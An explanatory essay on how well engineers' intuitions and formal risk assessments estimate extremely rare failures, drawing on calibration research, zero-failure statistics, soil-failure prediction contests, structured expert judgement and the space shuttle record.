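# How well calibrated are engineers' intuitions about extremely unlikely failures?

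## What does it mean to be well calibrated about a very rare failure?

Engineers who design aircraft, nuclear reactors, dams and spacecraft have to judge how likely these systems are to fail catastrophically, usually before any of them has failed. Their estimates tend to be very low: one in a thousand per flight, one in a million per year, or simply "not credible". Regulators rely partly on such estimates when they license plants, and project managers use them to decide which dangers to spend money on reducing.

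Two bodies of research can help us judge whether to trust the figures. Meteorologists, and later psychologists, have studied how stated probabilities compare with outcomes. As early as 1906, W. Ernest Cooke, the government astronomer for Western Australia, urged forecasters to attach a number to each prediction. From the late 1960s, nuclear engineers developed formal methods for calculating the probability of accidents that nobody had yet seen.

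### Calibration

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If an engineer is well calibrated, about 1 in 100 of the events they call 1 per cent likely will happen. If more happen, the engineer was too confident that nothing would go wrong, and if fewer happen, the engineer was too pessimistic. The table compares two imaginary engineers who each make 1,000 separate statements at every level of probability.

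| Stated probability of failure | Expected failures, well-calibrated engineer | Expected failures, overconfident engineer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 100 | 150 |
| 1 per cent | 10 | 30 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 10 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.1 |

The top rows make it easy to tell the two engineers apart. The overconfident engineer's worst error, a factor of 100, is in the bottom row, but the record there is almost useless because that engineer still has about a 90 per cent chance of getting through all 1,000 statements without a failure, and the well-calibrated engineer will almost certainly do the same.

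A single one-in-a-million claim is harder still to check. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976), in *Calibration of Probabilities*, point out that if someone gives a proposition a probability of 0.7 and it proves false, the assessment may still be sound. But if the same person gives 0.7 to 10,000 propositions and only 25 prove true, something is wrong. Even middling probabilities take a lot of data to check. The researchers simulated an assessor who said 0.2 when she should have said 0.35, and 0.8 when she should have said 0.7, and found that a 100-item test could make her look perfectly calibrated as much as half the time.

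A very small probability can be well calibrated when the mechanism behind it is simple and fully known. Goodwin and Wright, in *The limits of forecasting methods in anticipating rare events*, give the example of the UK national lottery, where a given set of numbers had one chance in 13,983,816 of coming up. Nobody needs to watch fourteen million draws to know that this figure is perfectly calibrated. A reactor is more complex and less fully understood, and its operator doesn't get the steady correction that a weather forecaster gets every morning. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A subjectivist view of calibration*, showed that coherent assessors can always expect to be calibrated if they learn the outcome of every earlier event before judging the next one. An engineer who judges rare disasters, however, may retire without having learned anything from outcomes.

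Engineers also state ranges, such as "between 1 in 500 and 1 in 5,000". Overprecision means giving ranges that are too narrow, so that the truth falls outside them more often than the engineer says it will. In *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, Moore and Healy distinguish it from two other kinds of overconfidence, overrating one's own performance and overrating one's rank among other people. An engineer who does neither can still give a range that is far too narrow.

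### What a clean record can support

The usual defence of a tiny estimate is that the thing has never failed. How much that is worth depends on how many chances it has had. If each trial fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that *n* trials all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the largest *p* that remains reasonably compatible with a clean record, set that chance to 5 per cent:

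(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

The last step uses the approximation ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p*, which is very close when *p* is small. The result is that after *n* trials without failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons reporting zero deaths from new keyhole operations, and gave it as valid for *n* above 30.

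The rule also gives the number of clean trials needed to support a claim that failure is rare. Supporting 1 in 100 takes about 300, and supporting 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000. Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* calculates how far self-driving cars would have to travel to demonstrate their reliability. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports one of the results, that the cars would need to travel 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. (Three divided by 275 million gives that rate.) For the computers that fly airliners, the tests would be impractically long. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* takes a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions and calculates how long a tester should expect to wait for one failure.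 The wait is over a million years with a single unit on test, and 114 years with 10,000 units.

The rule gives an upper bound on the failure rate, which people sometimes mistake for a best guess. After thirty tests without a failure, the bound is about 10 per cent, but an engineer who knows the machine need not believe the rate is that high. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002) argues that deliberately cautious bounds can backfire when used in later calculations, and that it is "better to be candid than conservative" and use everything one knows. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that the pessimism compounds when an analyst combines several such bounds.

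Estimates of very small failure probabilities therefore depend nearly entirely on prior knowledge. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) argues that someone who starts from ignorance and sees a program run for *t* hours without failing should give it an even chance of running another *t* hours. If the job requires a median time to failure of 1,000,000 hours and the budget allows 1,000 hours of testing, the tester must in effect believe that the program meets the requirement before the test begins. Generous safety margins, a simple design, or a long line of earlier models that each changed only a little can be good grounds for that belief. The quality of these arguments about the machine determines whether an estimate of "one in a million" means anything.

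### Three indirect tests

Since nobody can wait for 300,000 launches, the evidence about engineers' tiny probabilities has to be indirect.

One way to test calibration is to ask people questions whose answers are already known or soon will be. The experimenter asks for a range that should contain the truth 98 per cent of the time, repeats this over many quantities, and counts the misses. Lichtenstein and colleagues found that in such experiments 20 to 50 per cent of true values fell outside the range, instead of 2 per cent. Their review includes a 1969 study of business students by Alpert and Raiffa. Students who gave 98 per cent ranges missed 46 per cent of the time, and others, who gave ranges meant to miss only once in 500, missed 40 per cent of the time. The first group was wrong about 23 times as often as it should have been and the second 200 times, so the relative error grew as the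 stated probability shrank. However, these were students answering general questions, and even one in 500 is a long way from one in a million, so applying their overconfidence to the probabilities that matter for reactors is extrapolation.

Pooling instead tests predictions against real accidents across many plants. Suppose 500 plants each have a predicted accident frequency of 1 in 10,000 per year. In twenty years they accumulate 10,000 plant-years, so the predictions imply one accident. Zero, one or two accidents would be unsurprising, but four or more would happen only about 2 per cent of the time if the predictions were right. Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*, a guide for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, object that this kind of counting treats all plants as "exchangeable", as if they shared one design and one set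 of operating conditions and never improved. This is a strong objection to applying the pooled rate to a particular plant, but a much weaker one to testing the predictions, because one can add up the accidents predicted for each plant, however much the predictions differ, and compare the total with the number that occurred.

A bigger problem with pooling is the small number of accidents. Siu and colleagues estimate the underlying rate of core damage from one accident in about 3,840 US reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year). Their 90 per cent range runs from 1 in 100,000 to 8 in 10,000 per reactor-year, a factor of 80. A satisfactory total can also hide one very bad plant among many good ones.

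One can also test a single estimate by calculating how probable the observed accidents would be if it were true. At 1 in 100,000 per flight, the chance of at least one loss in 25 flights is 1 − 0.99999²⁵, or about 1 in 4,000. Either something very unlikely happened or the estimate was wrong. The test is weakened by selection, because people tend to apply it to systems that have already failed. Among 4,000 programmes with perfectly accurate estimates of 1 in 100,000, we would expect one to suffer such a loss in its first 25 flights, and everybody would hear about that one. A fair test also has to count the programmes in which nothing happened.

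### How a risk assessment arrives at a small number

A probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) estimates the probability of accidents by listing the sequences of events that could lead to them and combining the failure rates of the parts and people involved. Siu and colleagues describe it as an answer to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? The first comprehensive PRA for nuclear plants was the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975. The analyst starts from an initiating event, such as a burst pipe, and traces what can happen next as each safeguard works or fails. A diagram called a fault tree shows which combinations of smaller failures could cause each safeguard to fail.

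Take an invented plant whose cooling pumps run on grid power, with two diesel generators as safeguards. The grid fails once in 20 years on average, a frequency of 0.05 per year. A generator is useless if it does not start (probability 0.007) or if it happens to be under repair (0.003). Either is enough, so the fault tree joins them with an "or" and the probabilities add, to about 0.01. The pumps stop only if the grid fails *and* the first generator fails *and* the second one does, so these multiply:

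0.05 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000005 per year

That is once in 200,000 years. The analyst could estimate this rate without waiting for such a failure because grids and generators fail often enough for ordinary operating records to supply every input. Siu and colleagues report that the component failure rates in nuclear PRAs agree fairly well with such records.

The records do not show how the tree should be structured. Multiplying 0.01 by 0.01 assumes that the generators fail independently. If a flood or a batch of bad fuel also disabled both once in every 1,000 demands (a common-cause failure), the probability of losing both would be eleven times as high. The tree also includes only what somebody thought to include. Early assessments concentrated on reactors at full power, until a French study in 1990 found that, under some conditions, core damage could be about as frequent during shutdown and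 low-power running.

A PRA result is properly a spread of values, so it matters which single figure is taken from it. Siu and colleagues work through a case in which the analyst is 90 per cent sure that the core damage frequency (the expected number of accidents that seriously damage a reactor's core, per reactor per year) lies between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000. The median is then 1 in 100,000, but the mean is 2.7 times higher because the upper tail raises it. The mean, not the median, should match the count of accidents over a large fleet.

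They also insist that a PRA makes no prediction, just as the odds on two dice don't predict the next throw, and say that most of the accidents it covers are too rare for anyone to validate the model against accident statistics. This is a fair description of the method. But multiplying a frequency by a large number of reactor-years still gives an expected number of accidents, and it seems reasonable to judge the method by that number.

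### Five kinds of estimate

When people quote "the risk" of a disaster they may mean any of five quite different things.

An engineer's hunch is the number they give when a colleague asks for one on the spot. *Expert Elicitation for Reliable System Design* (Bedford, Quigley and Walls, 2006) summarises psychological research showing that simply asking someone for a probability does not produce an accurate one. A considered engineering judgement is the number the same engineer gives after looking at the test data, the drawings and the history of similar machines. The best such judgements come from structured interviews designed to catch known biases, including motivational bias, where the expert has an interest in the answer. A PRA result differs from both because an outsider can trace it back through its assumptions, though many of its inputs may themselves be judgements.

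A design target specifies how reliable a system should be. Littlewood and Strigini cite the requirement that critical systems on civil airliners suffer fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours. They defend it as sensible because a system that just meets it would still have about a 10 per cent chance of one such failure across 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft carries many such systems. The target becomes an estimate only when someone claims that the finished product meets it. That claim needs its own evidence, and Butler and Finelli's figure of a million years shows how little of it testing can provide.

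The fifth figure is the one management gives to the public or to the people paying. It may be based on any of the other four, or on none. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger, reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle on a flight at roughly 1 in 100, while management put it at 1 in 100,000. At management's figure, NASA could fly a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. Scoring that figure as what engineers believed would badly misjudge the engineers, and it would also be a mistake to score a missed design target as a failed forecast.

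### What one failure does to a tiny estimate

Suppose an observer hears both shuttle figures and is 90 per cent confident that the true risk of loss is 1 in 100,000 per flight and 10 per cent confident that it is 1 in 100. Then at least one shuttle is lost in 25 flights, as happened when Challenger was lost on the 25th. To apply Bayes' rule, the observer multiplies each belief by the probability of at least one loss in 25 flights if that belief were true.

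| True risk per flight | Belief before | Chance of at least one loss in 25 | Product | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 90% | 0.00025 | 0.000225 | 1% |
| 1 in 100 | 10% | 0.222 | 0.0222 | 99% |

The loss is almost 900 times as probable under the larger figure, and this likelihood ratio far outweighs the observer's initial 9-to-1 odds. Someone who started out 99.9 per cent sure of the 1 in 100,000 figure would end up about 53 per cent sure of it.

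Successes change belief far less than a failure does. If all 25 flights had gone well, belief in the failure rate of 1 in 100,000 would have risen only from 90 per cent to 92, because a system that fails once in 100 flights will usually survive 25 of them. Years of safe operation can therefore make an estimate of 1 in 100,000 look slightly better even when it is false.

The example is simpler than a real case because it allows only two possible failure rates. A fuller version would also assign some probability to rates in between, such as 1 in 1,000. Engineers also tend to find the cause of a loss and repair it, so the accident is evidence about the failure rate of the machine as it was flown, and the next version needs a new estimate.

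## How do engineers score when their judgements can be checked?

Some of the most direct tests come from geotechnical engineering, where engineers work out how much load the ground can bear. In these tests, engineers predict the height or load at which a structure on soft clay will fail, and someone then builds it higher or loads it until it does.

### Embankments and foundations

Hynes and Vanmarcke (1976) asked seven internationally known geotechnical engineers how high an embankment would have to be for the clay beneath it to fail. Each also gave a range meant to have a 50 per cent chance of containing the true height. None of the ranges contained it, according to Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) in *Facts vs. Fears*.

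If the seven had been well calibrated and their errors independent, the chance of all of them missing would have been 1 in 128. But their errors were probably not independent, because all seven were judging the same clay. If it was weaker or stronger than it looked, they would all have missed for the same reason, so the seven misses may be closer to one piece of evidence of poor calibration than to seven.

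The Malaysian Highway Authority organised a larger test in 1989. It surveyed the soft marine clay of the Muar valley in detail and invited thirty geotechnical consultants to predict how a trial embankment would perform, including its height at failure. The embankment failed when it stood 4.7 metres above the ground. *Probabilistic Stability Analysis of an Embankment on Soft Clay* (El-Ramly, Morgenstern and Cruden) shows that the consultants' predictions were widely scattered, even though they had all worked from the same measurements.

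El-Ramly and colleagues also calculated the chance of failure themselves, drawing the uncertain soil strengths at random 10,000 times and working out the safety factor (the strength available divided by the strength needed) each time. At 4.7 metres, the height at which the embankment fell, the average safety factor was 1.11 and the chance of failure was 24 per cent. So even by a careful calculation made years after the collapse, the embankment was more likely to stand than to fall. The collapse doesn't show that the model was wrong, because events with a 24 per cent chance happen often.

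The fullest published results come from Ballina in Australia, where researchers loaded two nearly identical concrete foundations, each 1.8 metres square, until the clay gave way. *Insights from a shallow foundation load-settlement prediction exercise* (Doherty, Gourvenec and Gaone, 2017) compares the outcome with 50 predictions from 88 people in thirteen countries. Practising engineers submitted 23, academics 16 and undergraduates 11. The foundations failed at 205 kilonewtons, the weight of about 21 tonnes. The predictions ranged from 130 to 2,240 kilonewtons, with an average of 404 and a median of 331. Only about 10 per cent came within 20 per cent of the true value, and 82 per cent dangerously overestimated the load the foundations could carry.

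The contestants evidently had the data they needed to predict the failure load, but many of them misread it. Doherty and colleagues put the strength measurements from the site into a simple computer model and got failure loads between 152 and 274 kilonewtons, depending on the kind of soil test they used. Two of the five kinds of test that the contestants could consult gave results within about 5 per cent of the true load. The researchers did already know that load, which makes it easier to settle on a good model.

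The same engineers were too pessimistic about how far the foundation would sink, so they were not optimists about everything. At half the failure load it sank 6 millimetres, and 88 per cent of them predicted more. Part of this pessimism follows from the first error, because anyone who overestimated the failure load then calculated the settlement under too heavy a load.

The contest results also can't be used to predict how often foundations collapse, because designers divide the calculated strength by a safety factor before deciding what load to allow. With a factor of 2, 17 of the 50 Ballina predictions would still have allowed a load greater than the foundation could bear. With a factor of 3, a common choice for foundations, only three would have, though three in 50 is still a far higher rate than one in a million.

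Engineers can also make up for inaccurate predictions by monitoring the ground as they build. *Insights from the Ballina bypass prediction exercise*, published in Australian Geomechanics, reports that they did this on the Ballina bypass, a road project, though at a cost. Monitoring works well for clay that settles over months, but it protects much less against a failure that gives no warning.

### Experts in other fields

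The engineers in the Ballina foundation contest gave single figures, so their answers don't show whether they knew how wrong they might be. Testing that requires asking for ranges. McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008), in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, gave the same 40 questions to 43 information technology professionals and 92 students at the University of California, San Diego. Half the questions concerned the IT industry and half the university, so each group was expert on only one half. For every question, participants gave a range that they were 90 per cent sure contained the answer.

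Experts and novices were about equally overconfident. The experts' ranges were centred closer to the truth, but they were also narrower, and the two effects cancelled out. If an expert's best guess is typically half as far off as a novice's and the expert's range is half as wide, their ranges will miss the truth equally often. The expert's range is still more useful, because it is narrower and closer to the truth. But someone who hears "I am 90 per cent sure" should discount it about as heavily from an expert as from a novice. In a second experiment, both groups expected the experts to be much less overconfident than the novices.

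Other professions have done about as badly. McKenzie and colleagues review a study of advertising, petroleum and money management professionals, whose 90 and 95 per cent ranges typically contained the truth only 40 to 60 per cent of the time. Currency experts who predicted exchange rates a day and a week ahead were no better. Auditors who estimated the balances in financial accounts did much better, with 98 per cent ranges that contained the truth 93 per cent of the time. But the experimenters had trained them in detail and let them revise their answers, so it is hard to know how much of their accuracy came from being auditors.

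The largest recent test was of national security officials, who, like engineers, give confident professional judgements on matters where mistakes can be disastrous. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) collected 63,130 judgements from 1,894 military officers and civilian officials at four defence colleges, who came from more than forty NATO allies and partners. They estimated the chance that statements were true, such as the claim that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Statements they called 90 per cent likely were true 57 per cent of the time, and those they called 10 per cent likely were true 32 per cent of the time. When they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

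Friedman also tested a brief remedy for overconfidence. Before answering the questions, a randomly chosen group of officials spent about two minutes reading about how overconfident earlier participants had been. Their average Brier score (the squared gap between the stated probability and the truth, so lower is better) was 0.274, against 0.291 for the others. Nearly all of the improvement came from greater caution. Someone who answered "50 per cent" to every question would have scored 0.250, which is better than either group's average.

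These were quick answers to a survey, and people may do better in their actual work. Friedman cites a study by Mandel and Barnes, which found that Canadian intelligence analysts were *under*confident in 1,514 forecasts. An engineer's hunch may likewise be a poor guide to the judgement they would reach after a month studying the drawings. But the Ballina contestants had a thorough site investigation to work from and still did badly.

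### Odds of a thousand or a million to one

All these tests concern fairly ordinary quantities and probabilities. Few experiments have asked people for probabilities anywhere near one in a million.

In 1977, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed lay people pairs of causes of death, asked which killed more people, and had them state the odds that their answer was right. The ratios below come from the results that Slovic and colleagues report.

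| Odds stated | Wrong answers expected | Wrong answers given | How many times too many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to 1 | 1% | 27% | 27 |
| 1,000 to 1 | 0.1% | 19% | 190 |
| 10,000 to 1 | 0.01% | 13% | 1,300 |
| 1,000,000 to 1 or more | 0.0001% or less | 10% | 100,000 or more |

People were reasonably well calibrated up to odds of about 3 to 1. Beyond 100 to 1, more confident answers were right more often, but by much less than the stated odds implied. While the stated chance of being wrong fell by a factor of 10,000, the actual error rate fell by less than a factor of three. People who gave odds of a million to 1 were right often enough to justify odds of only 9 to 1.

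To test whether people had misunderstood odds, the researchers gave a new group a 20-minute lecture on probability and calibration. This group used extreme odds less freely, but only 83 per cent of their answers at odds of 50 to 1 or more were right. In further studies, the researchers offered people a bet that would pay off only if their odds were not too confident. Most were eager to play, and they lost a good deal of money, which the researchers later returned.

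The ratios in the table do not apply directly to engineering. The participants were reporting how sure they felt, and some of the pairs were misleading. For example, 30 per cent of participants gave odds of more than 50 to 1 that homicide was more common than suicide, which is false. An engineer who multiplies the failure rates of three well-tested valves to get one in a million is calculating from test data. The experiment is more relevant to an engineer who says that a failure "can't happen" and, when pressed for a number, offers a million to one.

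A second study by the same research group seems to point the other way. In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) asked people who had answered an advertisement in a campus newspaper to estimate how many Americans died each year from each of 40 causes. The researchers told one group, for comparison, that motor accidents killed 50,000 people a year. This group's typical estimate was 379 deaths for botulism, which killed about two people a year, and 25,900 for heart disease, which killed 738,000. People overestimated rare causes and underestimated common ones. If this applied to engineers too, we might expect them to exaggerate the risk of rare disasters.

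The two findings are compatible, partly because they come from sorting the judgements in different ways. For example, an engineer might assess many dangers whose true risks are spread evenly over the powers of ten, with each judgement equally likely to be correct, ten times too high or ten times too low.

Of the dangers whose true risk is 1 in 1,000, the engineer calls a third 1 in 100, a third 1 in 1,000 and a third 1 in 10,000. The average stated risk is 3.7 in 1,000, so the engineer appears to exaggerate small risks. Of the dangers that the engineer *calls* 1 in 1,000, a third have a true risk of 1 in 100, a third 1 in 1,000 and a third 1 in 10,000. Their average true risk is 3.7 in 1,000, so the same engineer appears to understate small risks.

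The causes-of-death study measured what people said about events whose true frequency was known, while the odds experiment measured how often people's statements were true at the odds they gave. A regulator who receives an estimate knows the stated figure but not the true one, so the more relevant finding is that events people call nearly impossible happen more often than their stated odds imply.

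Random error can't fully explain the botulism figure, however, because Lichtenstein and colleagues used geometric means, in which an estimate ten times too high cancels out one ten times too low. The respondents also seem to have based their estimates partly on the figure the researchers supplied. A second group, told that electrocution killed 1,000 people a year, gave lower estimates than the first for 34 of the 41 causes, and its typical estimate for botulism was 88. Someone who knows almost nothing about botulism and adjusts down from 50,000 or 1,000 may well stop far above two.

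The researchers also named every danger on the list, whereas an engineer assessing a new machine has to think of the dangers first. Experienced car mechanics were almost as bad as lay people at noticing what was missing from a fault tree. An engineer could therefore overestimate each rare danger on a list and still underestimate the total risk.

The 1978 study is better known for claiming that people overestimate how common dramatic causes of death are and underestimate less dramatic ones, perhaps because newspapers cover dramatic deaths more. Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, looked for this pattern in later data from Germany and Switzerland and did not find it, although the media there also favoured dramatic deaths. Pachur compared only how people ranked the causes, so people may still overestimate very small numbers.

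### Failure rates of components

The inputs to a PRA ought to be more reliable than answers to a quiz, because engineers can count how often pumps and valves fail. If a type of pump fails to start once in 100 attempts, a record of 10,000 attempts will contain about 100 failures, enough to estimate the rate to within about 20 per cent. Siu and others report that the failure rates in nuclear PRAs agree with operating records. This is probably the best evidence in the engineers' favour, but it concerns events that happen often.

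The ranges around the final answers have been criticised more. Slovic and colleagues point out that when the Reactor Safety Study of 1975 assessed the probability of a core melt, it set its confidence bounds using the same procedure that had produced so much overconfidence in experiments. In 1978 the Lewis Committee, which officially reviewed the study, praised its advances but was "certain that the error bands are understated", though it could not say by how much. It blamed thin data, poor statistics and inconsistent handling of uncertainty throughout the calculation.

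Even if a range that is too narrow has the right median, it makes the mean too low. In the earlier example, the 90 per cent range for core damage spanned a factor of 100 and the mean was 2.7 times the median. If the analyst's real uncertainty spanned a factor of 1,000 and the median stayed the same, the mean would be about nine times the median, so widening the range alone would more than triple the expected number of accidents.

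### Testing the experts first

Structured expert judgement tests experts on questions with known answers, then gives more weight to the estimates of those who do better. Roger Cooke developed the best-known version, often called the classical model. Analysts have applied it to subjects including volcanoes, underground gas pipelines, erosion inside dams and the failure of Dutch levees.

The analyst first collects questions from the experts' own field whose answers the analyst knows but the experts do not. For each question, the expert gives three values that they think the true answer has a 5, 50 and 95 per cent chance of falling below. Over 20 questions, about 1 true answer should fall below a well-calibrated expert's lowest value, 9 between the lowest and middle values, 9 between the middle and highest, and 1 above the highest.

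The calibration score measures how well the actual counts fit this pattern. Let *pᵢ* be the expected share of answers in each part (0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05), *sᵢ* the share that the expert actually got and *N* the number of questions. The mismatch is

*D* = Σ *sᵢ* ln(*sᵢ*/*pᵢ*)

For a well-calibrated expert, 2*ND* approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The score is the probability that such an expert would show a mismatch at least this large by chance. It is 1 for a perfect fit and falls towards 0 as the fit gets worse.

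Take an invented expert, B, whose 90 per cent ranges contain the truth only half the time, which is about normal in the studies that McKenzie and colleagues review. Suppose B's 20 true answers fall evenly, five in each part:

*D* = 0.5 × ln(0.25/0.05) + 0.5 × ln(0.25/0.45) ≈ 0.51

2*ND* = 2 × 20 × 0.51 ≈ 20.4

A well-calibrated expert would do this badly only about once in 7,000 tests, so B's calibration score is 0.00014.

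An expert could score well on calibration by giving very wide ranges, so the method also rewards precision. The information score uses the same kind of formula to compare the expert's three values with belief spread evenly over a scale. The scale must be wide enough for the whole panel's answers; suppose it runs from 0 to 1,000. If Expert B typically gives 250, 300 and 350, and the more cautious Expert A gives 100, 350 and 600, B gets the higher information score. Each expert's weight is the calibration score multiplied by the information score.

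| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| True answers in the four parts | 2, 8, 8, 2 | 5, 5, 5, 5 |
| Calibration score | 0.62 | 0.00014 |
| Information score | 0.39 | 1.77 |
| Product | 0.24 | 0.00025 |
| Share of the weight | 99.9% | 0.1% |

B's ranges are five times narrower than A's, which raises B's information score, but B's calibration score is so low that B gets almost no weight. The analyst then uses these weights to combine the experts' answers to the questions whose true answers are not yet known.

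Such harsh weighting can penalise experts for bad luck when the test is short. If A had missed one more answer at each end, A's calibration score would have dropped from 0.62 to 0.10, and two misses in 20 can easily happen by chance. Several researchers prefer a simple average of the experts' answers, which needs no test.

Hathout, Vuillet and colleagues (2019), in *Expert judgments calibration and combination for assessment of river levee failure probability*, applied Cooke's method to engineers who assess French river levees. Unlike entrants in the contests at Muar and Ballina, these engineers had to estimate failure probabilities. One question described a levee 5 metres high with a calculated safety factor of 1.3, and gave the average and variability of its soil strength. The engineers had to estimate the probability that the downstream slope would slide in a flood that reached the crest.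 Each worked alone and gave 5th, 50th and 95th percentile estimates.

Weighting and combining the answers reduced the spread of the estimates and gave a better distribution than the experts gave individually. But the "true" answers came from a computer model. Hathout and colleagues drew soil strengths at random, checked each time whether the slope would hold, and took the proportion of failures as the correct probability. Engineers therefore scored well by matching the model, and if it left something out, an engineer who allowed for it would have scored worse.

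The great advantage of this design is that the analyst can make up as many levees as the test requires, including some with a computed failure probability of one in a million. A contest with real clay could not check anyone's judgement at that level. The design works less well for failures other than sliding. Sliding is the only mechanism for which the regulations and professional guidance contain a well-established criterion, and engineers have reached no real consensus on when a levee fails through internal erosion, overtopping or scouring. Engineers depend most heavily on judgement for those mechanisms, but an analyst would struggle to compute the probabilities needed to score it.

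## How did risk estimates for crewed spacecraft compare with the record?

NASA launched the space shuttle 135 times between 1981 and 2011 and lost two shuttles, each with a crew of seven. In 1986, hot gas escaped through a joint in one of Challenger's two solid-fuel boosters and ruptured the main fuel tank. In 2003, Columbia broke up during re-entry because insulating foam had struck its wing at launch and opened a hole in the heat-resistant edge. Engineers and managers estimated the chance of such a loss before, between and after the two accidents, so we can compare their estimates with the shuttle's actual record.

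### The shuttle estimates

In 1982, the year after the shuttle's first launch, the consultancy J. H. Wiggins Co. used engineering judgement to put the loss-of-crew probability (the chance that a single space mission kills its crew) at between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. The next year R. K. Weatherwax, of SERA Inc., took a similar approach but made more use of failure data, and arrived at about 1 in 35. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett report both estimates, which differ by a factor of at least about 30, in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*. According to Spaceflight Now's *NASA review clears SpaceX crew capsule for first astronaut mission* (2020), Bill Gerstenmaier, who led NASA's human spaceflight programmes until 2019, said that engineers had calculated a risk between 1 in 500 and 1 in 5,000 at the time of the first flight. After the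 Challenger accident, Feynman heard estimates of 1 in 100,000 from management and about 1 in 100 from working engineers.

If the risk per flight is *p* and stays constant, the chance of at least two losses in 135 flights is

1 − (1 − *p*)¹³⁵ − 135 × *p* × (1 − *p*)¹³⁴

The second term is the chance of no loss and the third is the chance of exactly one. At 1 in 100 this comes to 0.39.

| Estimate | Risk per flight | Losses expected in 135 flights | Chance of two or more |
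|---|---|---|---|
| Management | 1 in 100,000 | 0.001 | about 1 in a million |
| Wiggins, lower figure | 1 in 10,000 | 0.014 | 1 in 11,000 |
| Wiggins, higher figure | 1 in 1,000 | 0.14 | 0.8% |
| Working engineers | 1 in 100 | 1.4 | 39% |
| Weatherwax | 1 in 35 | 3.9 | 90% |

Two losses all but rule out management's figure and the lower Wiggins figure, and they make 1 in 1,000 look unlikely. They are too few to show whether the working engineers or Weatherwax came closer. At 1 in 35 we would expect about four losses, but the chance of two or fewer is still 26 per cent. The 95 per cent range for the average risk runs from about 1 in 560 to about 1 in 19.

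NASA's first in-house probabilistic risk assessment of the shuttle, in 1995, covered the propulsion and only three of the orbiter's systems. It put the chance of losing a shuttle at 1 in 131 per flight. An unpublished analysis in 1998 put it at 1 in 234. Both came after the Challenger accident, so only the loss of Columbia bears on their accuracy. That loss is weak evidence, because even at 1 in 234, the chance of at least one loss in the roughly 40 flights after the 1990s was about 16 per cent.

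The full PRAs that NASA produced after Columbia gave risk estimates between 1 in 61 and 1 in 90. Hamlin, Canga and colleagues, in *2009 Space Shuttle Probabilistic Risk Assessment Overview*, report 1 in 85 and note that this agrees well with the record at the time, two losses in 129 flights. But the analysts knew about both losses when they built the model, and they would have looked for a mistake if it had given 1 in 10,000. The agreement is therefore much weaker evidence than a correct forecast would have been.

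The stated uncertainty also seems too small. The 2009 assessment gave a 90 per cent range from 1 in 59 to 1 in 123, a factor of about two, although NASA's central estimates had varied by a factor of nearly four since 1995. Some of that variation reflects changes to the shuttle and to what the analysts included, but an outsider in 1998 would still have been wise to assume a range wider than a factor of two.

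### Boosters and main engines

Estimates differed largely because some people started from how often rockets had failed and others from how carefully NASA had built the shuttle. Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, used the failure record. Feynman reports that Ullian counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Some of these were early flights of new designs, so Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer figure for mature rockets. He thought special care might bring the rate below 1 in 100 but doubted that anyone could achieve 1 in 1,000. These rates are for a single rocket, and the shuttle had two boosters, so the risk of a booster failure on each flight was about twice as high.

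NASA officials objected that these were uncrewed rockets, and that with a crew aboard "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether they meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be. The officials seem to have treated a design target as a measured probability.

The officials had a point about extra care. Of the 270 boosters flown over the whole programme, one failed. At a failure rate of 1 in 50, we would expect about five failures, and the chance of seeing no more than one is only 3 per cent. At 1 in 100, it is 25 per cent. An estimate based only on the record of older rockets would therefore have been too pessimistic about the shuttle's boosters, but by a far smaller factor than management's estimate was too optimistic.

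Engineers disagreed about the chance that the shuttle's three liquid-fuelled main engines would cause a mission to fail. Those at Rocketdyne, which made the engines, put it at 1 in 10,000. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center said 1 in 300, an independent consultant said 1 or 2 in 100, and NASA management said 1 in 100,000. The Rocketdyne engineers presumably knew the engines best, but they also had the most reason to judge them favourably.

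Feynman started from the engines' record of about 16 serious failures in about 250,000 seconds of operation, 13 of them in the first half of that time and three in the second. He guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one more surprise. An engine fires for about 500 seconds per mission, so that means one surprise per 500 missions for each engine. A shuttle has three engines, which raises the risk, but some failures would affect only one engine, and the shuttle could abort on the other two. Feynman concluded that he could not justify an estimate below 1 in 500 per mission, even counting only unknown faults. Known but unsolved problems, such as cracked turbine blades, added to the risk.

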